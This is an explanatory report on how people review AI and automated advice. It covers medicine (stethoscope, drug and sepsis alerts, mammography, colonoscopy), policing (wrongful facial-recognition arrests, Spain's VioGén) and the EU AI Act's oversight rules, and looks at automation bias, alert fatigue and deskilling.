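Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, report a trial in 205 UK general practices. They randomly chose 96 practices to receive AI stethoscopes and training, while the other 109 carried on as usual. The device records 15 seconds of the heart's sounds and electrical activity. Three algorithms then give yes/no answers about weak pumping (a sign of heart failure), atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that can lead to a stroke) and valve disease.

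After a year, practices with AI-enabled stethoscopes diagnosed new cases of heart failure at 0.94 times the rate of practices without them (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined* (Hinze) reports no significant increase in diagnoses of the other two conditions either.

Clinicians rarely used the AI stethoscope. The 972 who tried it recorded 12,725 examinations, or about 13 each. By the end of the year, 70% of the practices had stopped using it or used it infrequently, according to the British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds*. Kelshiker, quoted in Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, explains that the device added steps to routine care and worked poorly with the practices' electronic records.

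The device's false alarms may also have discouraged clinicians from using it. A blood test or scan showed that two-thirds of the patients it flagged for heart failure did not have it. If it flags one patient in ten, a GP who uses it 13 times will see about one flag, probably a false one, which is too little experience to judge whether the device is useful.

News reports in August 2025 described the trial as a success based on a different analysis, in which patients examined with the device were 2.33 times as likely to get a heart failure diagnosis as similar patients in the other practices. The biostatistician Thomas Lumley explains in StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026) that this comparison is no longer randomized. It covers only about half of the examined patients, because the researchers couldn't link the rest to their records, and it depends on how well they matched those patients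 with others. A reader of the blog adds that the examined patients were older and more often had high blood pressure and kidney disease.

The trial's own numbers also make a true doubling hard to believe. The examined patients were 1.8% of everyone registered with the practices that had the device. If they had only an average patient's chance of a heart failure diagnosis, and the device multiplied it by 2.33, diagnoses across those practices would have risen by about 2.4%. But these patients had symptoms such as breathlessness, so their chance was surely higher than average. If it was five times as high, diagnoses would have risen by about 12%. The main result's confidence interval makes a rise of more than 2% unlikely. Much of the apparent benefit therefore probably comes from which patients the clinicians chose to examine. The matched comparison's confidence interval is wide (1.28 to 4.26),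 and an effect near the bottom of that range would fit the main result better.

The practices that stopped using the device may not have been under-relying on it, since not using a tool is a mistake only if it would have helped. The trial is good evidence that supplying AI stethoscopes in this way did not increase diagnoses, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if clinicians used them regularly.

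### Overriding drug alerts

Clinicians can't leave prescribing software unused, because it interrupts them when they order a drug. In *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides*, Edrees, Amato and Wong (2020) studied more than 16,000 warnings about possible drug interactions. Prescribers overrode nearly 96% of them. Reviewers who read the patients' charts judged 45.4% of the overrides appropriate. For the most serious interactions, prescribers overrode 87% of the warnings, and reviewers judged only 0.5% of those overrides appropriate.

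There were 5.1 adverse drug events for every 100 overrides. The reviewers judged more than half of the overrides to be wrong, but at least nine in ten overrides were not followed by harm. A prescriber who wrongly dismisses a warning will usually see no harm and may take this as confirmation that the warning was useless.

Inappropriate overrides are more dangerous than appropriate ones. A 2020 systematic review, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, describes a study that found 16.5 actual or potential adverse events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. The gap was widest for warnings about patients with poor kidney function, at 30.8 per 100 compared with none. Reviewers may be more likely to judge an override inappropriate when the chart shows that the patient later came to harm, which would exaggerate these differences.

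Whether it is reasonable to override an alert depends heavily on the kind of alert. *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and Slight, 2018) covers nearly 340,000 overrides over three years. Almost all overrides of warnings about duplicate drugs and allergies were appropriate, whereas most overrides of warnings about kidney function or age were not. A hospital that tried to lower its overall override rate might therefore waste most of its effort on alerts that doctors are right to dismiss.

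Doctors who override a warning may still follow some of its advice. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 interaction warnings. The most common reason they gave was that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%). Another was that they would adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). In both cases, the doctors kept the prescription but said they would follow the advice on making it safer.

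*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports something similar for an alert about high blood pressure in people with kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 742 times out of 1,243. In 650 of those cases, they said they would first measure the blood pressure again, review the chart or talk to the patient. These are sensible steps before changing somebody's medication, but they were all logged as overrides.

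Doctors also override alerts because of what they know about the patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 warnings about patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Doctors accepted 63% of these warnings overall, but 96% when the patient had not taken this type of drug before and only 40% when the patient had. Many presumably reasoned that a patient who had already taken the drug safely could take it again. That reasoning may be right for a short course at the same dose but wrong if the patient now needs a higher dose for longer.

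The design of the alert can matter more than what the doctor thinks of it. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, a 2026 study at a specialist hospital, sorted alerts into three levels of severity:

| Level of alert | Prescriptions flagged | Prescriptions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
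| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |

The hospital sent more than 50,000 reminders, and these stopped 517 prescriptions. Mandatory alerts worked 96.9% of the time, but an alert that a doctor can hardly refuse is no longer advice, so this rate is little evidence of whether doctors agreed. If the software wrongly issues a mandatory alert, the doctor has little chance to correct the error. Mandatory alerts therefore suit drug combinations that are almost never safe, and the study recommends reserving them for contraindications.

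### The sepsis model and its replacement

Sepsis alerts are harder to get right than drug alerts, because the software has to predict an illness instead of looking up a rule. Epic, an electronic health records company, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* summarises an independent test, published in 2021, in which the model performed poorly. It caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were right. Its AUC was 0.63, which means that if you picked one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, it would give the first a higher score 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

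*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, after nurses complained that there were too many.

In 2022, Epic released a second version that each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. The first version had used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs, so it could flag patients whose doctors already suspected an infection. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 healthcare organizations still used the first.

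*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The second version did better in all four, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92. With each version set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13–26% of the patients flagged by the second version developed sepsis, compared with 7–14% for the first. The typical warning came about two to ten hours before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

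Clinicians would see many more false alarms than those percentages suggest. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so one patient can trigger many alerts. Wong and colleagues counted each score separately and found that a hospital would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found a similar difference in 31,951 visits to three hospitals near Boston. The second version ran there without showing staff its scores, so it couldn't have influenced treatment. When the researchers counted each prediction instead of counting each patient once, false alarms rose from 6 to 24 for every true one, and the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62. The hospitals used the model without local adjustment, which probably made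 the results worse.

Hospitals often silence repeated alerts for several hours after the first one. Wong and colleagues recommend this because it greatly reduces the number of alerts. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the AUC dropped to 0.53, hardly better than chance. A false alarm at noon can silence a true one at six, when the patient is getting sick. Hospitals that silence alerts should check which warnings they lose.

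### When ignoring an alert is reasonable

Staff dismiss many sepsis alerts. A poster published by Vizient (2024), an American company that works with hospitals, gives a cancellation rate of 50–85% for alerts about sepsis that develops during a hospital stay. In interviews for *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system*, clinicians said they dismissed Epic's alert when it conflicted with their own assessment, interrupted urgent work or concerned a patient already being evaluated for sepsis.

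A correct alert can come too late to be useful. *Do Customized Electronic Health Records-Based Sepsis Alerts Help Clinicians Treat Suspected Sepsis* examined 7,084 emergency patients with suspected sepsis. The alerts did not lead to faster antibiotic orders overall. For 22% of the patients, the alert appeared after a doctor had already ordered antibiotics. If the doctor then dismissed the alert, a log would still record this as an override of correct advice.

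Suppose 4 of every 100 alerts are true, and one of those 4 concerns a patient already on antibiotics. If a proper check takes five minutes, a doctor would spend more than eight hours checking the 100 alerts to help at most three patients. A doctor with a full ward can't do that without neglecting other patients, so glancing at the patient's name and clicking "dismiss" may be the best use of the time.

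For the hospital, though, the same numbers may justify checking the alerts. About 10% of the patients with sepsis in Wong and colleagues' study died in hospital. If an earlier warning prevented a fifth of such deaths, checking 100 alerts would save 0.06 lives on average. Saving one life would take about 1,700 alerts, or 140 hours of work, which is less than a month of one nurse's time. If the assumption about preventing a fifth of deaths is roughly right, that would be well worth the cost, and the hospital should pay someone to check the alerts instead of blaming doctors for dismissing them. But the assumption is uncertain, because Wong and colleagues did not study whether the model reduces deaths.

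*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that ignoring bad alerts becomes dangerous when it turns into a habit and people ignore good ones too. In *Evaluation of overridden drug utilization review (DUR) alerts*, pharmacists overrode between 1 and 89 alerts each time they reviewed a prescription, often out of routine.

Adding information to an unpopular alert doesn't seem to help. In *Lessons learned from sepsis microlearning intervention* (2025), researchers attached a short lesson for nurses to a sepsis alert. The alert appeared more than 30,000 times, but nurses opened the lesson 30 times, and patients did not get antibiotics any sooner.

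Becker's Hospital Review's *Early warnings, few false alerts* reports that 89% of doctors and nurses adopted a sepsis tool developed at Johns Hopkins, compared with around 10% for older tools. The founder of the company that sells the tool led the research. Adoption shows only that staff were willing to respond to the tool, so a hospital would still need to check whether they responded correctly.

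### Mammography screening: AI in place of a second reader

Breast screening programmes have had better results by changing who reads which scan. In many European countries, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the Swedish MASAI trial, software first scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas on the image. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores. Radiologists still read every mammogram and decided which women to call back for more tests.

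Sánchez brings together the three reports from the trial, which randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. The callback figures below come from an early report on the first 80,033 women.

| Result | Double reading | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 10,000 women | 50 | 64 |
| Cancers that appeared before the next screening, per 10,000 | 17.6 | 15.5 |
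| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of women without cancer who got a correct all-clear | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women called back, per 10,000 | 200 | 220 |

The number of readings fell by 44%, from two per woman with double reading to about 1.1 in the AI group. Radiologists therefore skipped the second reading for nearly nine in ten women in that group.

Interval cancers, which appear between screenings, are a good test of whether the remaining radiologist is still paying attention. British readers in the eye-tracking experiment missed more of the cancers that the AI had failed to mark. If that had happened often in MASAI, the missed cancers should have appeared later as extra interval cancers, but there were slightly fewer interval cancers than with double reading. That small drop could be due to chance, and the results are also consistent with an increase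 of up to 18%. Some radiologists may well have overlooked cancers because the software gave a low score, but the cancers it helped them find more than made up for any they missed.

In MASAI, screening with AI found 14 more cancers per 10,000 women, but only about two fewer cancers per 10,000 appeared before the next screening. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have caused symptoms in that time. Some would have become dangerous later, and finding them early could save lives. Others may have been growing too slowly to ever cause harm, in which case the women went through treatment they did not need. The trial did not measure such overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

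MASAI differed from the sepsis alerts in three ways that probably helped. Radiologists were going to read the mammograms anyway, so the software did not interrupt other work. It also reduced the overall workload, whereas the stethoscope and the alerts added to it. Finally, the human check had a clear purpose, since a radiologist looked at every image and could find a cancer the software had missed.

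Other programmes have removed the specialist. Sánchez describes a trial in which software alone read the images to screen 900 people with diabetes for eye damage. It detected 87.2% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. When software is this accurate on a routine question and a positive result leads to an eye examination, having a person approve every result may add little except delay. Somebody would still have to check that the software remains accurate.

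### Deskilling: colonoscopy after the AI is switched off

People's unaided skill limits how well they can check AI advice, and working with AI may erode that skill. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark possible adenomas on the screen during the procedure. In one randomized trial of 685 patients, which Sánchez reviews, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. In another, of 1,058 patients, the rates were 29.1% and 20.3%.

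In a Polish study published in 2025, Budzyń and colleagues examined how doctors who had got used to AI software performed without it. They compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after hospitals introduced it. The share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of about a fifth.

This may be deskilling. A doctor who relies on the software to draw a box around each growth could gradually stop scanning the edges of the picture. But a before-and-after comparison can't separate a loss of skill from other changes. If patients in the second period were younger, for example, they would have had fewer adenomas to find. Once a hospital has the software, the patients chosen for a colonoscopy without it may also differ from those examined before it arrived. Doctors may have been busier in the second period. They may also have been less careful on days when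 they knew the software was off, which would be a change of habit and easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

A randomized trial could settle much of this. Some doctors would use the software for six months while others did not, and researchers would then compare how both groups perform without it. They could retest everyone a few months later to see whether any lost skill came back. Sánchez's October 2026 review still relies on the one before-and-after study and concludes that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting the effect is.

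Even if the whole fall was deskilling, it would not automatically be a reason to give up the software. Suppose it raises the detection rate by 9 percentage points when it is on, as in the trial with 1,058 patients, and costs 6 points when it is off. A hospital would then find more adenomas overall as long as it used the software in more than 40% of colonoscopies. (This mixes results from different countries, so it's only a rough guide.)

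Deskilling would do more damage where the doctor's main job is to catch the AI's mistakes. In colonoscopy, the software can miss an adenoma, and the patient then depends on a doctor who may have become worse at finding adenomas unaided. Usage records would not show this, because a missed adenoma goes unnoticed until it becomes a cancer years later. A hospital could check for deskilling by having doctors do a random sample of colonoscopies without the software and tracking their detection rates, though the patients in that sample would lose the software's benefit.

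### Agreement, inattention and patient outcomes

Usage records for every tool share a limitation: they don't show why a clinician accepted a recommendation. The clinician may have agreed with it, not paid attention, or feared that overriding it would look bad in a malpractice case.

| What the log shows | Possible explanations | What would help to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor accepted the advice | Agreement after a check; inattention; the doctor had already decided to do the same | How often the doctor also accepts advice that proves wrong |
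| The doctor overrode the advice | Disagreement; a plan to follow it later; the advice was out of date | Later orders and tests, and a review of the patient's chart |
| The doctor did not open the tool | Distrust; lack of time; no suitable patient | Interviews, and a count of patients for whom the tool was meant |

The time a doctor spends on an AI recommendation can hint at whether they considered it, since nobody can read a page of reasoning in two seconds. But an experienced doctor may recognise a good recommendation almost immediately, and a tired one may look at the screen for a minute without taking anything in.

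The surest way to find out whether human review of AI advice helps is to measure what happens to patients, but this is rare. Drug alerts were already widespread when Nanji and colleagues published their study, but had yet to improve clinical outcomes. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 140 studies, found that the 20 on screening and triage focused on workflow, time and efficiency, alongside detection rates. One of its examples, a sepsis study, measured how often alerts led to action and how often staff completed the screening, but also deaths, adjusted for how ill the patients were.

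*Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a review from October 2026, reports that 74.1% of 54 randomized trials had results that favoured AI. This figure includes results of any size, and it covers organizational benefits such as saved time as well as patients' health. Of 14 trials of software that predicts risks or supports decisions, ten had positive results. Those with neutral or mixed results often delivered the AI's output as an alert that interrupted clinicians and required a response. In one of them, by Wright and colleagues, the software found many more diagnoses missing from patients' records than usual practice did, but doctors accepted few of its alerts and the quality of care did not significantly improve.

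## Case histories of failed human review

Usage records rarely show what people were thinking when they accepted or dismissed advice. Lawsuits, investigations and good reporting sometimes do, because somebody asks each person what they saw and why they let the error pass. These cases can show how several reviewers in a row missed the same mistake, but not how often this happens.

### Robert Williams and the stolen watches

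In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in his driveway, in front of his wife and two small daughters, for the October 2018 theft of five watches from a Shinola store. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented Williams, calls this the first publicly reported case of a false facial recognition match leading to a wrongful arrest (*Williams v. City of Detroit*). Most of the details here come from the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which gives Williams's side. Detroit settled the case without admitting liability.

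Facial recognition software compares a picture of a face with a database of photos and lists the most similar ones. In March 2019, a detective submitted a still from the store's security video. The thief wore a baseball cap and was facing away from the camera, and his face was dark and blurred. The detective could have rejected the picture as useless, but Detroit had no facial recognition policy at the time, so it had no minimum standard for image quality.

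The request went to Jennifer Coulson, an image examiner with the Michigan State Police, who described her search under oath in the ACLU's *Videotaped deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (2023). Two algorithms each returned 243 photos. An old driver's licence photo of Williams came ninth on one list, and he did not appear on the other. When a lawyer asked what she had done with the information that he was missing from the second list, Coulson answered, "Nothing." The state also had a newer licence photo of Williams, which had not come up as a likely match, and no protocol required her to check for that.

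Coulson seems to have compared the faces carefully. She named more than a dozen features that she thought matched, including the tip of the nose and the thickness of the lips. But the software had selected these photos because they resembled the picture, so an innocent man on the list would also share many features with the thief. She sent her report, without the two lists, to her supervisor's supervisor for peer review. The reviewer therefore couldn't see the eight photos that had ranked above Williams's, and agreed with the report.

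The report that Detroit police received prominently warned that it was only a lead and did not justify an arrest. The detective who took over the case in May 2019 could have checked where Williams was during the theft and learned that he was driving home from work outside the city. Police also had a licence plate from other thefts they suspected the same thief had committed, and it had no connection to Williams.

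The detective arranged a photo line-up. A salesperson had talked to the thief face to face, but none of the store's employees took part. The detective instead asked a security contractor who had seen the thief only on video. The contractor already knew about the facial recognition match. She picked Williams after comparing the six photos with a still from the video while two detectives stood nearby.

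Three more people could have stopped the arrest. A sergeant in an administrative job, with no investigative experience, approved the warrant request because nobody in the detective's chain of command was in the office. The prosecutor's office and a magistrate then approved it. The request included a facial recognition "hit" and an identification from a line-up. According to the complaint, it omitted that the picture was of poor quality and that the contractor had never seen the thief in person. Neither the prosecutor nor the magistrate received the video.

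In September 2019, before anyone acted on the warrant, Detroit banned facial recognition searches for non-violent thefts. But the police department did not apply its new policies to earlier searches, and the warrant stayed in force.

Investigators realised that Williams was not the man in the picture when they questioned him in jail and he held it up next to his face. He spent about 30 hours in custody, the last eight of them after this conversation.

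Each reviewer had less information than the one before. Coulson had two lists with a similarity score under each photo, the peer reviewer had a single report, and the magistrate had only the word "hit". Adding another reviewer at the end would probably have changed nothing, because that person would have read the same summary.

### Why a witness can't confirm a match

A witness who picks the matched person out of a line-up may not be providing independent evidence. The facial recognition software chose that person for looking like the culprit, while the other people in the line-up usually match only a general description. The ACLU of Minnesota warns that the witness is therefore more likely to pick the matched person, even when the match is wrong.

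Suppose police put 1,000 suspects in six-person line-ups, and 100 of the suspects are guilty. Witnesses pick out 60 of the guilty suspects. When the suspect is innocent, half of the witnesses pick somebody anyway. If the innocent suspects look no more like the culprit than the other five people do, a sixth of these picks will be of the suspect. That makes 75 false identifications among the 900 innocent suspects, so 60 of the 135 suspects identified, or 44%, are guilty.

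Now suppose that software found the suspects by their resemblance to the culprit, and 60% of the mistaken picks are of these suspects. That makes 270 false identifications, so only 60 of the 330 identifications, or 18%, are correct. The witness repeats the software's mistake because both are relying on the same resemblance. The contractor in Detroit added even less, because her only evidence was the video that the software's picture came from.

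In the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026), lawyers for Robert Dillon describe how software matched him to grainy pictures of a man who had tried to lure a child at a fast-food restaurant. A witness who worked at the restaurant then picked Dillon's photo from a line-up. Police arrested Dillon in August 2024, although he lived more than 300 miles away.

The police had already found reasons to doubt the match. An employee had described the culprit as a regular customer, and a search of licence plate readers had found no trace of Dillon's car nearby. His lawyers say the police did not tell the court about either. If so, the magistrate could not have known that other evidence contradicted the match and the witness. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

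### What Detroit changed

Detroit paid Williams $300,000 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*). The city also accepted new rules, which appear in full in the *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024). The court can enforce the settlement until June 2028.

| What went wrong for Williams | Rule in the settlement |
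|---|---|
| Nobody mentioned that a newer photo of him had failed to match | The report must give the number and dates of other photos of the same person in the database |
| The peer reviewer saw only the finished report | A second examiner and a supervisor must both sign off on the lead |
| The witness had seen only the video and knew about the match | Witnesses must have seen the suspect in person, and officers may not tell them about the match |
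| Detectives who knew the suspect stood beside the witness | An officer who doesn't know who the suspect is must show the photos, one at a time |
| Police had only the match and the line-up | An arrest requires further independent, reliable evidence |
| A sergeant from outside the chain of command approved the request | Two commanding officers must approve it in writing |
| The magistrate read only that there was a "hit" | Officers must attach the report, which lists the picture's flaws, to the warrant request |

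The requirement for independent evidence would probably have protected Williams, because the police had none. The double sign-off is weaker, since the rule doesn't specify what the second examiner has to look at. A second examiner who sees only the finished report could repeat the earlier mistake.

Another rule bars the photo that the software matched from the line-up. This would not have protected Williams either, because the detective used his newer licence photo. A different photo still shows a man the software picked for his appearance. The settlement therefore requires a supervisor to confirm, before any photo line-up, that independent evidence points to the suspect.

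Detroit police also use the software much less. OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026), a machine-written summary of a news report, reports a 91% drop in searches since 2023. Fewer searches should lead to fewer wrongful arrests even if officers are no better at recognising a false match, so a fall in wrongful arrests would not by itself show that the new reviews work.

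### Arrests nobody counts

A Washington Post investigation in January 2025 found that the shortcuts taken in Detroit were common elsewhere. According to Fortune (2025), 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people with no evidence beyond a facial recognition match. In most of these cases, officers had not gathered basic information such as alibis and had ignored evidence that contradicted the match.

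One of the people arrested was Christopher Gatlin, a 29-year-old father of four with no apparent connection to the crime scene. It took him more than two years to clear his name, according to the text of the investigation in the AI Incident Database.

By June 2026, the ACLU knew of 15 people in the United States whom police had wrongfully arrested after software produced a false match. One man from North Carolina spent three months in a Florida jail and lost his job, his home and custody of his children. More cases have since become public. In September, *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) linked a string of such arrests to faulty use of the software and a lack of investigative rigour.

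In November, a federal judge in Kentucky let Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit proceed against a detective who had allegedly relied on a face recognition match alone. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the judge saw good reason to think the detective would not have got a warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio. As in Detroit, the magistrate could review only what the detective chose to include in the warrant application.

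The true number of wrongful arrests is probably higher than 15, but nobody knows by how much. Newser's *A Growing Problem* (2025) quotes the Post's warning that the eight it had found were "probably a small sample". Most departments don't have to report that they use the software. Biometric Update's *Police use FRT in exactly the ways critics fear* explains that people under arrest often don't know police used the software, so they can't challenge the match.

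Successful reviews are even harder to count. Coulson testified that she writes up a comparison only if it produces a lead, so there is no report when she correctly rejects a face on the list. A state could have hundreds of correct rejections for every wrongful arrest, or very few, and its records would look much the same. A short record of each rejected search would at least make it possible to check.

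### Low scores for women in danger

Police in Spain use software called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who reports domestic violence will be attacked again. The estimate helps determine how much protection she gets. In Madrid in 2022, an officer answered VioGén's 35 yes-or-no questions about Lobna Hemid, such as whether her husband had used a weapon. The Star (2024), carrying a New York Times investigation, reports that VioGén rated her risk as low. The police accepted the rating and sent her home without further protection. Her husband spent that night in jail, was released the next day, and killed her seven weeks later.

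The officers could have raised Hemid's rating by hand, but officers seldom do. A 2014 study cited in BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* found that officers accepted VioGén's rating 95% of the time. The Markup (2022) reports the same figure from an outside audit that had limited data.

As in Durham, officers may have been checking the ratings even though they usually agreed with them. But according to Spain's Interior Ministry, about 8% of women with a negligible rating and 14% of those with a low one reported being harmed again. Officers changed only 5 ratings in 100, so they can't have caught all of these cases, even if every change was correct.

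Raising a risk rating unnecessarily uses police time, but failing to raise one that is too low can lead to a death, so officers could do more good than harm even if most of their increases were unnecessary. They would still need some idea of which ratings to doubt. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports that few officers have training in gender-based violence, and that some of those without it follow the software blindly.

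The rating can also influence later decisions. reframe Tech describes a mother who asked a judge to stop her husband from visiting their children. The judge refused, partly because the police had rated the risk as low, and seven months later the husband killed the children. A judge may take a police rating for the considered opinion of an officer who met the woman, but the officer may simply have accepted the software's answer.

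Deaths like these don't show that women would be safer without VioGén, which The New York Times credited with reducing repeat attacks overall. In a sample of 98 victims of domestic homicide in Spain from 2010 to 2022, 55 had a negligible or low risk rating, as do most women in the system.

Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* found that one in seven women who asked the police for protection in 2021 received it. If these were the women rated medium or higher, they accounted for 43 of the 98 deaths and would have been nearly five times as likely to be killed as women with lower ratings. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different years, but it suggests that the ratings do contain information about risk. Still, most of the deaths were among women with lower ratings, who get the least protection.

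Eticas also found that VioGén gave too little weight to psychological violence and that, among women killed by their partners, those without children had received systematically lower risk ratings. An officer who knew this could be more suspicious of a low rating for a childless woman whose partner controls and threatens her.

The Interior Ministry introduced a new version, VioGén 2, in January 2025, and removed the negligible rating. Women who would have received it now get at least a low rating without an officer having to override the system. The change would not have helped Hemid, who was already rated low and needed someone to question that rating.

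### Thirty-eight tablets instead of one

In 2013, a nurse at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) Medical Center gave a 16-year-old boy 38½ antibiotic tablets instead of one. The automation that failed followed fixed rules and involved no AI. Robert Wachter, a doctor at the hospital, reconstructs the case in *The Digital Doctor* (2015).

The boy weighed 38.6 kilograms, and the hospital calculated doses by weight for patients that light. A junior doctor ordered 5 milligrams per kilogram, or 193 milligrams. The tablets contained 160 milligrams, so the pharmacist asked her to re-enter the order with that dose. She typed 160 into a field set to milligrams per kilogram. The software multiplied this by the boy's weight and produced an order for more than 6,000 milligrams.

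The doctor dismissed a software alert about the overdose. The pharmacist, who expected an order for 160 milligrams, also dismissed an alert. Both had learned from experience that alerts were rarely worth reading. The hospital's pharmacists saw alerts on nearly half of about 350,000 medication orders a month, and an alert about a huge overdose looked much like one about a trivial problem.

A robot then packed the tablets, so nobody had a chance to notice the number while counting them out. The nurse, who normally worked on another ward, thought 38½ tablets seemed strange. But she knew that a doctor and a pharmacist had approved the order, and when she scanned the tablets, the bar-code system showed the dose as correct. The boy took them all. Hours later he had a seizure, but he survived.

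The doctor and the pharmacist relied too little on the alerts, and the nurse relied too much on the scanner, taking its confirmation as a second opinion on the dose. The scanner had worked as intended. It checks whether the medicine matches the order, so it can catch the wrong tablets but not a wrong order.

Fewer trivial alerts might have helped the doctor and the pharmacist notice the overdose. They would not have helped the nurse, who needed to know what the scanner checked and to feel free to call the pharmacist when something looked wrong. Software that enforced a maximum dose would have stopped the order before it reached her.

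## Legal duties and liability of human reviewers

The nurse who gave the 38½ tablets could have refused, but she had no easy way to learn that the scanner hadn't checked the dose. Laws on human review usually give reviewers the power to refuse but seldom require anyone to show that reviewers can tell when they should.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on AI. It sets special duties for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes some AI for criminal proceedings and some AI in medical devices. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

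- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- stop the system safely

Hospitals, police forces and other organisations that use a system are its "deployers". They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires them to monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell providers and authorities about risks and incidents.

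None of these duties applies yet. An amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review reports that it moved the start of the duties for stand-alone systems, including AI in law enforcement, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives a start date of 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

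Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, write that Article 14 appears to be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They point out that Article 14 makes providers responsible for awareness of automation bias, although deployers control many of its causes. A provider can design a clear screen and put a warning in the manual, but it can't stop a hospital from giving a doctor too many patients. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers share the duty, because Article 14 should determine what training and support their reviewers need. This reading is plausible, but the text doesn't state it explicitly.

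A regulator would also find it hard to prove a breach. Awareness is a state of mind, and one wrong approval doesn't show that a reviewer was biased, since careful reviewers also miss errors. Laux and Ruschemeier expect regulators to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine the reviewers' training and how quickly they approved decisions.

People may disagree about whether a decision was wrong. In one of Laux and Ruschemeier's examples, ten men and ten women apply for a job, and an AI selects four of the men and three of the women for interview. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's 80% minimum for fairness, but selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. A reviewer who approved the list may have relied too much on the AI or reasonably thought that a difference of one person meant little.

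The Act doesn't mention under-reliance. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers may therefore push reviewers to overrule their systems too often, for example by stressing doubts about the output. Lawmakers may have preferred human mistakes to handing decisions to machines. That preference is harmful in places like the mid-Atlantic bail courts, where most judges' overrides made decisions worse.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. In the Williams case, a second examiner read only the first one's report, which would hardly count as separate verification. However, EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities where the rule is considered disproportionate, so it may not protect some of the people with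 the most to lose from a false match.

### When a human decision still counts as automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with safeguards, or made with the person's consent.

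An organisation can't necessarily avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee sign each decision. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice considered how lenders used its scores. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that the test is whether the score was decisive for the loan, even if a bank employee had the power to decide otherwise. They conclude that a hospital or bank could meet the AI Act's oversight duties and still be making what the GDPR counts as automated decisions.

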